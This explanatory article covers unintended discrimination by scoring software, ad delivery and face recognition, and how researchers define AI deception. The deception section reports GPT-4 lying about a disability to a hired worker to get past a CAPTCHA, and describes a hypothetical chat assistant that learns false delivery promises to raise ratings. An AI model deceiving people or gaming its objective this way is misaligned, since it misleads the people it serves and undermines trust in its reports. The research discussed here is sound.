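# Unintended discrimination and deception by algorithms, and the case for testing and oversight

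## What does it mean to discriminate or deceive without intending to?

Banks, employers, insurers, hospitals and government offices use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or a visit from a fraud investigator. Much of this software gives each person a score. Language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to produce new text, answer the public's questions on these and most other subjects. Both kinds of software have caused harm that nobody intended.

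Unintended discrimination occurs when a system disadvantages a protected group although nobody meant it to. A protected group is people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Unintended deception occurs when a system regularly leads people to false beliefs although nobody built it to do so. In both cases, "unintended" refers to the intentions of the people who designed, bought or ran the system. The term can apply to a developer who had no way of knowing about the problem, and also to a manager who received three complaints about it and did not act on them.

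### How a scoring system learns, and how it errs

A hypothetical lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers. Each record contains some inputs (income, years in the current job, number of late bills) and a label, which is the outcome the lender wants to predict, in this case whether the borrower defaulted. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, calls each pair of inputs and label a training example. A learning algorithm uses these examples to find a formula that turns inputs into a score. One common method, least squares, writes default as 1 and repayment as 0, calculates (score − label)² for every past borrower, and picks the formula with the smallest total. With unlimited data, the best score by this measure is a frequency. If 30 of every 100 people with a given income, job history and number of late bills defaulted, the next applicant who matches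 them scores 0.30.

Somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the lender refuses the loan. If turning away a good customer costs as much as lending to a bad one, the threshold that minimizes losses is 0.5. A lender that loses far more on a default than on a missed sale will set it lower, and will refuse more people who would have paid. So people choose the inputs, the label and the threshold, and they can make all three choices without considering any protected group.

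Now 1,000 new people apply, and 100 of them would default. The base rate, the share of a group that has the trait a system predicts, is 10 percent. Suppose the system flags 80 of the 100 defaulters and also 90 of the 900 who would have repaid. Those 90 are false positives, people whom the system flags wrongly. The lender refuses all 170 people flagged. Although the false positive rate is only 10 percent (90 of 900), 53 percent of the refusals (90 of 170) are mistakes.

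The second figure, the share of refusals that are mistakes, depends on the base rate. If the base rate falls to 2 percent and the system stays the same, it flags 16 of 20 defaulters and 98 of 980 good payers. Now 86 percent of the refusals are mistakes, though the false positive rate is still 10 percent. Overall accuracy is no help here, because the system is right about roughly 90 percent of these applicants, while a worthless program that approved everybody would be right about 98 percent. If the two sets of applicants are two ethnic groups, it is hard to say which figure should be equal between them. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) notes that two popular measures of fairness usually cannot both hold.

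### Discrimination by treatment and by effect

US law recognises two forms of discrimination at work, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a city's tests for firefighters, describes both. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats people worse because of their race, sex or religion. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others, even unintentionally, and the employer cannot sufficiently justify it. European law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination.

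A lender that deducts points from Black applicants commits disparate treatment. If it instead scores everyone on late bills, and so refuses Black applicants more often, it faces at most a claim of disparate impact, a form of liability that remains controversial. But a company can also use a neutral criterion to discriminate deliberately. A Brookings Institution report from around 2019 gives the example of a company that tests a job skill, which is fair in itself, but tests only the members of one protected group.

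Legal scholarship on algorithms has mostly focused on cases in which no one planned the harm. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued that imperfect data can pass the prejudices of earlier decision makers on to an algorithm. In their view, programmers hardly ever choose this discrimination deliberately. It is usually an "unintentional emergent property" of using the algorithm, so its source is hard to find and hard to explain to a court. Their claim is about how the harm starts, and it leaves open what people knew by the time the system had been running for a year.

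### Deception by effect

Deception is harder to define because the everyday word seems to imply intent. Lying certainly requires it. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying requires that a person make a statement to someone else, believe the statement to be false, and intend the other person to believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether deceiving also requires intent. In the encyclopedia's example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul comes away expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers hold that Steffi has deceived Paul by accident. Many others use "deceive" only for intentional acts and would say only that she misled him.

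Much research on AI avoids the question of intent by defining deception through its effects. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically causing false beliefs as a way of reaching some outcome other than truth, whether or not the system literally has beliefs or goals. Under this definition, a system can deceive unintentionally if it regularly causes false beliefs and does so because causing them served its objective, meaning whatever quantity its training or instructions push it to increase.

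A second invented firm delivers parcels and keeps adjusting its chat assistant to raise customer ratings. Customers with late parcels give better ratings when the assistant promises delivery tomorrow, so after enough adjustments it promises this to nearly everybody. Nobody at the firm asked for false promises, but customers still end up with a false belief because the promise raised the ratings.

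Small changes to the story make it a different kind of case. If a corrupted record makes the assistant give one customer the wrong day, that is an ordinary error. If the assistant has no record of the parcel and makes up a plausible tracking number, that is a fabricated answer, which specialists call a "hallucination", and the missing record is enough to explain it. If a clerk knows that the parcel is lost and types "tomorrow" to get rid of the customer, the clerk is lying.

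Fabricated answers are a borderline case of deception. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes three signs that a falsehood has become strategic: it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what people believe and do. An invented reference that happens to please one reader does not qualify. Nor does "bullshit", the philosophers' term for talk that is indifferent to truth, as long as any benefit is a by-product. But if the pleased reader's rating is used in training, the habit may well develop all three signs, and nobody could tell from a single answer whether it had.

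The definitions by effect also differ in borderline cases. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adds the condition that the algorithm must not itself operate as though the falsehood were true. The parcel firm's system meets that condition if its software books the van for Thursday while the chat window shows the customer Tuesday. A language model that repeats a popular misconception because it was common in the training text probably does not meet the condition, yet Park and colleagues count such imitation among their examples. Chen and colleagues set intention aside but still compare what the listener believes with the "signaler's belief", so their definition keeps some mental vocabulary.

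### The quarrel over the word

Several researchers think "deceive" is too strong a word. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research on "scheming" AI with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those attempts collapsed after one of the researchers, Herb Terrace, reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in some AI research, which relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, and attributes intention to a system when an inadvertent factual error would explain its output.

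Park and colleagues report that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, got past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) by tricking a human worker with a story about a vision disability. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a researcher, not the model, suggested hiring the worker through the site TaskRabbit, and that the researcher did the web browsing because the model could not. OpenAI never published the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell what hints the model received. Nobody disputes that the story about a disability was false, but the episode cannot show whose plan it was to deceive the worker.

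In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes a machine whose announcements are determined by two coin flips. The first determines whether it says "I will" or "I will not" trade on insider information, and the second whether it says it will or will not admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Judged by output alone, the machine counts as deceptive, though nothing in it selects the concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov therefore considers Park and colleagues' definition of deception useful for sorting risks but too coarse for identifying causes.

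Shkolnikov also offers a way to tell deception from error. A system might deny a trade that took place, which protects the gains, or confess to a trade that never took place, which gains nothing. A system that merely makes mistakes would not be expected to favour the profitable falsehood. If the preference for a falsehood rises and falls with the advantage of misleading somebody, that is evidence that misleading them is part of why the system produces it. Even then, Shkolnikov adds, the strategy may have come from the training text or the prompt and not from the model.

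Park and colleagues reply to the objection that language models only play roles, or only predict the next word, by arguing that some of the roles are deceptive and that some predictions leave people with true beliefs while others leave them with false ones. They also find it plausible that current systems have beliefs and goals, based on functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is whatever plays the right part in producing behaviour. The definition of deception by effect does not depend on that argument. It requires no evidence of a mind, but it does require more than a collection of false outputs. There must be evidence of a pattern, and of a link between the pattern and the objective.

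### Four degrees of "no malicious intent"

A company that says it never meant any harm could be in any of four quite different situations. The invented lender can illustrate all four.

1. Harm nobody could easily foresee. The lender compared refusals by ethnic group before launch and found no gap. A year later a large employer closes, one group falls behind on its bills for a few months, and the score misreads them as bad risks.
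2. Harm nobody looked for. The gap was in the lender's own records from the start, and nobody counted.
3. Harm that somebody warned of and the people in charge ignored. An analyst did count and wrote a memo. The manager never followed it up.
4. Harm that the people in charge knew of and tolerated. The managers read the memo, accepted the figures and kept the system because a new one would cost money.

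In one documented case, a program that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care did harm that nobody had looked for. It ranked patients by their expected medical costs and so underrated the needs of Black patients, because hospitals spent less on them at the same level of sickness. According to the Brookings Institution, "routine statistical tests" would have revealed the disparity, but hospitals were using this and similar software to manage care for 200 million people before outside researchers came across it. Whether the harm came from a mistake depends on what the buyers wanted. Predicting costs was a mistake if they wanted to find sick patients, but if they only wanted to cut spending, it suited their purpose, and the objection is to that purpose.

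A system can also change degree while its code stays the same. Once the analyst's memo arrives, somebody has warned of a harm that nobody had looked for before. Published findings serve as the same kind of warning to a whole industry, so a developer who today picks medical costs as a stand-in for illness can hardly call the result unforeseeable.

The degree of intent affects the remedy, including how much money a plaintiff can recover. Title VII, the part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, originally gave successful plaintiffs only remedies such as back pay and reinstatement, as the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Kolstad v. American Dental Assn* recounts. Congress added compensatory and punitive damages in 1991, but the U.S. Code's *Damages in cases of intentional discrimination in employment* expressly excludes practices that are unlawful because of their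 disparate impact. For punitive damages, the employer must also have acted "with malice or with reckless indifference" to the victim's rights, in the statutory words that the Department of Justice quotes. Good faith can also limit what an employer owes. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces these laws, gives the example of an employer that failed to make a reasonable accommodation but owes only back pay, not damages, because it had consulted the person concerned and honestly believed it had done enough.

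An applicant rejected by an untested hiring program may recover lost wages, while one who can prove that the employer intended that result can seek much more. An ignored memo does not by itself turn disparate impact into intentional discrimination, though a plaintiff's lawyer would surely present it to the court. If not knowing about a disparity limits what a company owes, the company has some reason not to measure it. The Brookings report observes that weaker exposure to disparate-impact claims has reduced developers' incentive to test.

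The remedy also varies. Harm that nobody could foresee calls for monitoring after launch, because no test before launch would have caught it. If the harm was foreseeable but nobody checked for it, a test may be enough. If someone found the harm and a manager ignored the finding, another test will not fix the problem, and the organisation needs a person with the authority to stop the system. Managers who know about the harm and accept it will probably act only when keeping the system costs them more than replacing it.

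## How can an algorithm that never sees race discriminate by race?

A program can discriminate by race even when its data leaves race out. The hospital software had no data on race, but it underrated the needs of Black patients because its developers had picked a label that meant different things for different groups. In other systems, the remaining inputs reveal the missing trait, or the software optimizes for clicks and low prices in a market where some people cost more to reach than others.

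### The wrong label

Many American hospitals run care-management programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals buy software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial product. The researchers obtained its scores, its inputs, the quantity it predicted, and the medical records of the people it scored, a combination that outsiders rarely get. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients enrolled between 2013 and 2015.

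The software took in a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but the manufacturer had excluded race. The software learned to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the care program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

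Obermeyer and colleagues looked for bias by checking calibration. A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. In symbols, E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White], where R is the score and Y is the outcome that matters. The researcher has to choose Y, and in this case whether the score appears biased depends on that choice.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar health care costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol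 and anemia results than White patients with the same score.

Lower spending on equally ill Black patients explains both results. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare make it harder for poorer patients to get care, and that distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients also play a part, but they cannot tell from their data how much each contributes.

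Suppose each chronic condition adds $3,000 a year to a patient's bill, but a Black patient's total is $1,801 lower than that of a White patient with the same conditions. A White patient with four conditions then costs $12,000, and a Black patient with the same four costs $10,199. Software that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the White patient higher, and the Black patient would need about 4.6 conditions to be ranked equally. Better data or a better formula would not help, because the predictions are already perfect. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health". Adding race to the inputs would not have helped either, since the software could only have used it to predict spending more accurately.

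A hospital could easily have checked for bias and missed this. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of the patients the software put forward automatically, and their average score was slightly higher than that of White patients. Anyone who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients. But Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and the bias appeared only when the researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

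By the best-known estimate, 46.5 percent of the patients the software picked should have been Black, instead of 17.7 percent. The figure comes from a simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues. They took White patients just above the 97th-percentile line and Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. No hospital ever enrolled patients this way. The simulation also used recorded illness, which a program that scores patients in advance can only estimate.

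A second exercise comes closer to what a developer could build. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method and left out race; only the label differed. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients among the top 3 percent of scores | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
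|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but the model trained on illness was worse at finding the most expensive patients. The experiment is better evidence than the simulation that the label caused the disparity, because the models differed only in their labels.

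Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. In 2019 they were still working on a better version and hoped to include it in a future round of development. Doctors who reviewed the original scores had corrected only a small part of the bias.

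The manufacturer plausibly did not know about the problem. Predicting costs was standard across the industry, including at nonprofit hospitals and government agencies. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used programs, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. A careful buyer who consulted that evaluation would have seen the software tested against costs, the same label that caused the problem.

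The same thing can happen wherever people record the label unevenly. Police data contain the crimes that officers detect, and officers watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. A program that an employer trains on supervisors' ratings predicts the ratings supervisors will give, including any prejudice in them.

### Proxies among the inputs

A proxy is a measurable thing that stands in for another. The hospital's label used costs as a proxy for illness. Inputs can also be proxies for a protected trait, in which case deleting the trait itself may do very little to prevent discrimination.

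Suppose the invented lender trains a new program on its loan officers' past decisions. The records cover 500 people from group A and 500 from group B. The two groups repay equally well, but the officers were prejudiced and approved 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. If the program's only input is each applicant's group, it scores everyone in group A at 0.60 and everyone in group B at 0.30. If the lender then approves scores above 0.5, it approves everyone in group A and no one in group B.

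The lender now deletes the group column but keeps the postcode. In group A, 400 people live in the north of the city and 100 in the south. In group B, 100 live in the north and 400 in the south. The officers ignored postcodes, but they still approved 270 of the 500 people in the north (240 from group A and 30 from group B), or 0.54, and only 180 of the 500 in the south (60 from group A and 120 from group B), or 0.36. The program therefore approves people in the north and refuses people in the south.

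Next the lender adds a second input, which of two schools the applicant attended. Four-fifths of group A went to the first school and four-fifths of group B to the second, regardless of where they live. Applicants from the north who attended the first school now score 0.58, those from the south who attended the second score 0.32, and everyone else scores 0.45. The first two scores are close to the 0.60 and 0.30 that the program produced when group membership was an input, though it now uses only two harmless-looking facts.

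| Basis of the decision | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| The loan officers' own judgment | 60% | 30% |
| Program with the group column | 100% | 0% |
| Program with postcode only | 80% | 20% |
| Program with postcode and school | 64% | 4% |

Deleting the group column narrowed the gap from 100 percentage points to 60. That is still twice the gap in the prejudiced officers' decisions, because the threshold turns a moderate difference in scores into approval for one district and rejection for the other. If the lender also deleted the postcode and the school, it would lose any real information they carry about repayment, and a program with dozens of other inputs can often find another combination that tracks the group. The lender also needs to know who belongs to which group to fill in the table, so if it destroys the column instead of only withholding it from the program,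 it can no longer see the gap.

Amazon had a similar problem with sex instead of race. According to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the company began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, made 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. Amazon had received those résumés over ten years, mostly from men.

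By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not neutral between the sexes. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. These terms are close proxies for the applicant's sex, and Amazon's engineers edited the programs to treat them neutrally. Other proxies were much harder to spot. The software gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", which nobody would have thought to put on a list of forbidden words.

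Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said that, besides being biased, the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned results almost at random, which retellings often leave out. Amazon would have faced a harder test of its principles if the tool had worked well for the company but discriminated against women.

The evidence is thin for such a well-known case. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources, and the article does not give the rating gap between men and women or the number of applicants affected. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at them but never relied on the rankings alone. The account is fairly favourable to Amazon on intent, because the team checked, found the problem, tried to repair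 it, and could not be sure that the repair would hold. Language models that screen applicants can pick up far more of these verbal clues.

### Optimising for clicks or cost

Online advertising can produce a disparity even when an advertiser targets everyone. Each time a person opens Facebook, ads compete in an automated auction. To choose the winner, Facebook roughly multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that this person will click or take some other desired action, then adds a score for the ad's quality. Higher prices for reaching some people can therefore change who sees an ad, as can predictions about who will click.

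*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) studied an advertisement for a website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The same advertisement ran on Facebook in 191 countries and targeted both men and women aged 18 and over. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was widest in the prime working years, and men aged 35 to 44 saw it 45 percent more often than women of the same age.

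Lambrecht and Tucker found that women clicked on the ad more often than men when it was shown to them (0.167 percent of showings, against 0.131 percent), so a lack of interest among women does not explain the gap. A shortage of women on Facebook does not explain it either, since they were at least as active there as men. The gap also did not vary reliably with a country's record on women's education, employment or equality, but this check was weak. World Bank data on each measure were missing for more than half of the countries, and the analysis treated those countries as if they did not score above the median.

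The remaining explanation is price. Companies that sell household goods bid up the cost of reaching women, who make many of the purchases. For example, a shampoo brand might offer 30 cents for a woman's click, while a careers website's competitors offer at most 15 cents for a man's. If the careers website bids 20 cents for everyone, and its advertisement is equally appealing, it will reach the men but not the women, even though no bidder has a view on whether women should become engineers.

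The website paid about 12 cents per click for either sex, but it paid only for the auctions it won, and it may have lost most of the expensive ones. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore collected the bids that Facebook recommended for different groups, and found that women were on average more expensive to reach. This evidence is indirect, because Facebook did not reveal how it calculated the recommendations or who won the individual auctions. Similar campaigns on three other platforms also reached more men than women.

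The obvious way to correct the unequal effect was to run separate campaigns for men and women, with a higher bid for women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, the platform automatically refused the advertisement, because US law against unequal treatment does not allow an employment advertisement aimed at only one sex.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation more directly in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran identical Facebook advertisements, none targeted at men, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 percent of the people reached at the lowest budgets and less than 45 percent at high budgets.

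Besides budget, an advertisement's content affected who saw it. With the same budget and target audience, an advertisement about bodybuilding reached more than 75 percent men, while one about cosmetics reached more than 90 percent women. Most of the difference came from the pictures. The difference was present from the start, before many people could have responded, which suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the images itself.

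To test this, Ali and colleagues took pictures that stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98 percent transparent. People saw blank white squares, but the files still contained the image data. When the researchers targeted these advertisements at all US adults on Facebook, the audience was roughly 60 percent men for the invisible "male" pictures and roughly 45 percent men for the "female" ones. Viewers could not have told the squares apart, so their reactions could not have produced the difference.

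Race was harder to study because Facebook did not report it to advertisers, but North Carolina's public voter records list it. Ali and colleagues uploaded a target audience of White voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, then used Facebook's figures on where the ads were shown to estimate the race of the people who saw them. About a tenth of the times the ads were shown, it was outside the chosen regions, so the researchers could not classify those viewers by race.

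They then advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, targeting the same audience at the same time and with the same budget. The lumber advertisements reached an audience over 90 percent male and over 70 percent White, while the janitor advertisements reached one over 65 percent female and over 75 percent Black. Because all the advertisements faced the same competitors, prices alone could not explain why they went to such different people. The audiences for housing advertisements also varied, from about 51 percent to more than 72 percent Black.

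These figures describe the researchers' own advertisements, and Ali and colleagues do not claim that every lumber company's advertisements reach the same audience. They use the word "skew" and do not call every difference discrimination, since few people would object if a cosmetics advertisement reached mostly women. Skew is more serious in advertisements for jobs and housing. Someone who never sees a job vacancy cannot apply for it, and neither that person nor the employer will know why.

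### What has changed since the advertising studies

Both studies describe Facebook before a series of legal cases. In 2019 the company settled several lawsuits by removing age, sex and postcode from the options for targeting housing, employment and credit advertisements. Removing these options has the same weakness as deleting the group column from the lender's data. Advertisers can no longer exclude people by those traits, but the delivery software still chooses who in the target audience sees each advertisement. Ali and colleagues warned that broader target audiences would give that software more influence.

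In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a later suit over the delivery of housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the housing law at the time, and to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The department announced the following January that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026.

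For each group, the system compares e, the group's share of all the advertisements that Facebook recently showed to the eligible audience, with d, its share of the showings of this particular advertisement. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |e − d|. If e is 50 percent for both men and women, but 40 percent of this advertisement's showings go to men and 60 percent to women, the variance is 10 percent. The system then raises or lowers bids to bring the shares closer together. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings, the settlement requires 91.7 percent to have a variance of no more than 10 percent by sex, and 81 percent to meet the same limit by race.

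To measure variance by race, Meta has to estimate people's race from their surnames and postcodes. The bidding software receives the latest measurement of this variance, but not any individual's race. This repair would have been impossible without using information about race.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by running pairs of identical advertisements and labelling one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the advertisements run with the system on, which makes it look somewhat more effective than it is, but the raw figures also showed a clear change in the audience. Black users made up 60 to 65 percent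 of the audience for a hair product advertisement without the system and 43 to 44 percent with it.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit, where the settlement sets no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advertisement as an employment or credit advertisement, Black users still received 55 to 60 percent of the showings, so the system had barely any effect. That test used one advertisement and three audiences, and a larger test might find a larger effect. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) raises the concern that delivery may still be discriminatory in fields such as education, insurance and healthcare.

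The correction also reduced the number of people the advertisements reached by about 10 percent across all 36 pairs, and raised the advertiser's cost per thousand people reached by about 12 percent. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw less of it, which philosophers call levelling down. The settlement does not forbid this. It measures balance by how many times an advertisement is shown, not how many people see it, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman would count as perfectly balanced. Imana and colleagues tested another method, which splits the budget between groups, and found that it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

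European authorities have since ruled on job advertisements. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook had shown ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). That October, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar finding of indirect sex discrimination, which Meta rejected (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*). By then, Meta had ample warning of such effects from the published experiments, a court settlement and its own correction system for housing ads.

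## Why does face recognition misidentify some groups more often?

Face-recognition software can make more mistakes about some groups than others even if it is never given a person's race or sex. It compares measurements of faces, and for some groups those measurements are less reliable for telling strangers apart. In a police search, a mistake harms someone who resembles the suspect but has nothing to do with the crime.

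### How a face search works

Suppose a detective wants to identify a thief in a picture from a shop's security camera. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every photograph in a reference database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then returns the photographs with the highest scores, called a candidate list. In British police forces, an operator checks the candidates and passes any match to the investigators, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

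The police can limit the length of the list and set a match threshold, the lowest score at which a photograph may appear on it. Without a threshold, every search returns somebody, so if the thief's photograph is not in the database, everyone on the list is the wrong person. A high threshold leaves the list empty in most such cases, but it also removes some correct matches, especially when the original picture is blurred.

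A small difference between groups in the chance that two strangers falsely match grows in a large search. Suppose two strangers from one group have a one in ten million chance of scoring above the threshold. If p is that chance and N is the number of photographs searched, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 180,000 photographs, that is 1.8 percent. If the chance for two strangers from another group is six in ten million, about 10 percent of searches of the same size return at least one false match.

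Uneven training data can make face recognition misidentify some groups more often. Developers train the software on photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person get a high similarity score and pictures of different people get a low one. If few of the photographs show Black women, the software has few examples for learning to tell them apart, and two Black women who are strangers will tend to get a higher score than two White men who are strangers. Using the same match threshold for everyone then rejects nearly all false matches between White men but accepts many between Black women.

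### From *Gender Shades* to the current tests

Public concern about these errors grew after Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades* in 2018. They tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, but the study prompted NIST, the US standards agency, to test face recognition for differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

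At NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms and found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Rates were generally high for people from Africa and East Asia and low for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, which is consistent with training data causing the differences, though NIST did not investigate the cause. A few search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, showed no detectable gap in false positives. By 2019, therefore, buyers had reason to ask about the problem and to expect that some suppliers had dealt with it.

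NIST still tests new algorithms, and large gaps remain. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the system that performed best in March 2025 produced false positives for West African women over 65 at 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This ratio compares two extremes and does not show how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in a million comparisons, the women's would be about one in 2,800. That rate might be tolerable for unlocking a phone, but not for searching millions of photographs.

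### The test of the UK police database

The Police National Database lets forces across the UK share information. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), it is used for about 25,000 face searches a month, against some 19 million photographs of people whom the police have detained. The Home Office added face search in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021 with software from Cognitec. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that many of the people in the photographs were never charged with a crime.

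Researchers tested this software for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using pictures of 401 volunteers. Most of the volunteers were actors and extras, and the youngest were police cadets. The researchers added these pictures to a database of about 180,000 police custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and White men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

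Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. The differences between groups appeared in searches for people who were not in the database, where the software should have returned nobody. At a threshold of 0.80, it wrongly returned somebody in 0.04 percent of these searches for White subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, almost all the errors involved women, whose error rate was 9.9 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for men.

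These numbers depend heavily on the threshold. The table converts the laboratory's percentages into wrong results per 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database. Its last row gives the correct matches per 1,000 searches for people who are in it.

| | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| White women | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| Asian men | 4 | 53 | 158 | 386 |
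| Asian women | 0 | 30 | 209 | 480 |
| Black men | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
| Black women | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| Correct matches, all groups | 974 | 990 | 995 | 998 |

At a threshold of 0.80, Black women are wrongly listed at almost 100 times the rate of White women. At 0.70 the ratio is less than five, but far more people of every group are wrongly listed. The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise. The rate for White subjects has a standard error as large as the rate itself and probably rests on a single wrong result. The rate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent. The gap itself is not in doubt, because chance alone would produce differences this large in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

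Results differed between Black women and Black men, and people under 42 had many more false positives than older people, so race alone does not explain the pattern. The laboratory did not examine how Cognitec trained the software, so its test cannot confirm that uneven training data was the cause.

At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed more people, especially Black subjects. It found 98 percent of the Asian subjects who were in the database, 91 percent of the White subjects and 87 percent of the Black subjects. At 0.85 it found about 97 percent of both Black and White subjects, and the differences in false positives were too small to be statistically significant. On these photographs, the police could have removed most of the bias with little loss in the software's ability to find people.

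The volunteers' faces were generally in focus and well posed, unlike those in many security camera stills, although the researchers did not control the lighting in most of the pictures. The real police database is also about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's, so each search has many more chances of finding a lookalike. The arrest figures that the laboratory used contain 68 White men for every Black woman, so a White man has far more potential lookalikes in police records than he had in the test. The real error rates are therefore probably higher than the laboratory's at the same threshold, and the gap between groups may be narrower.

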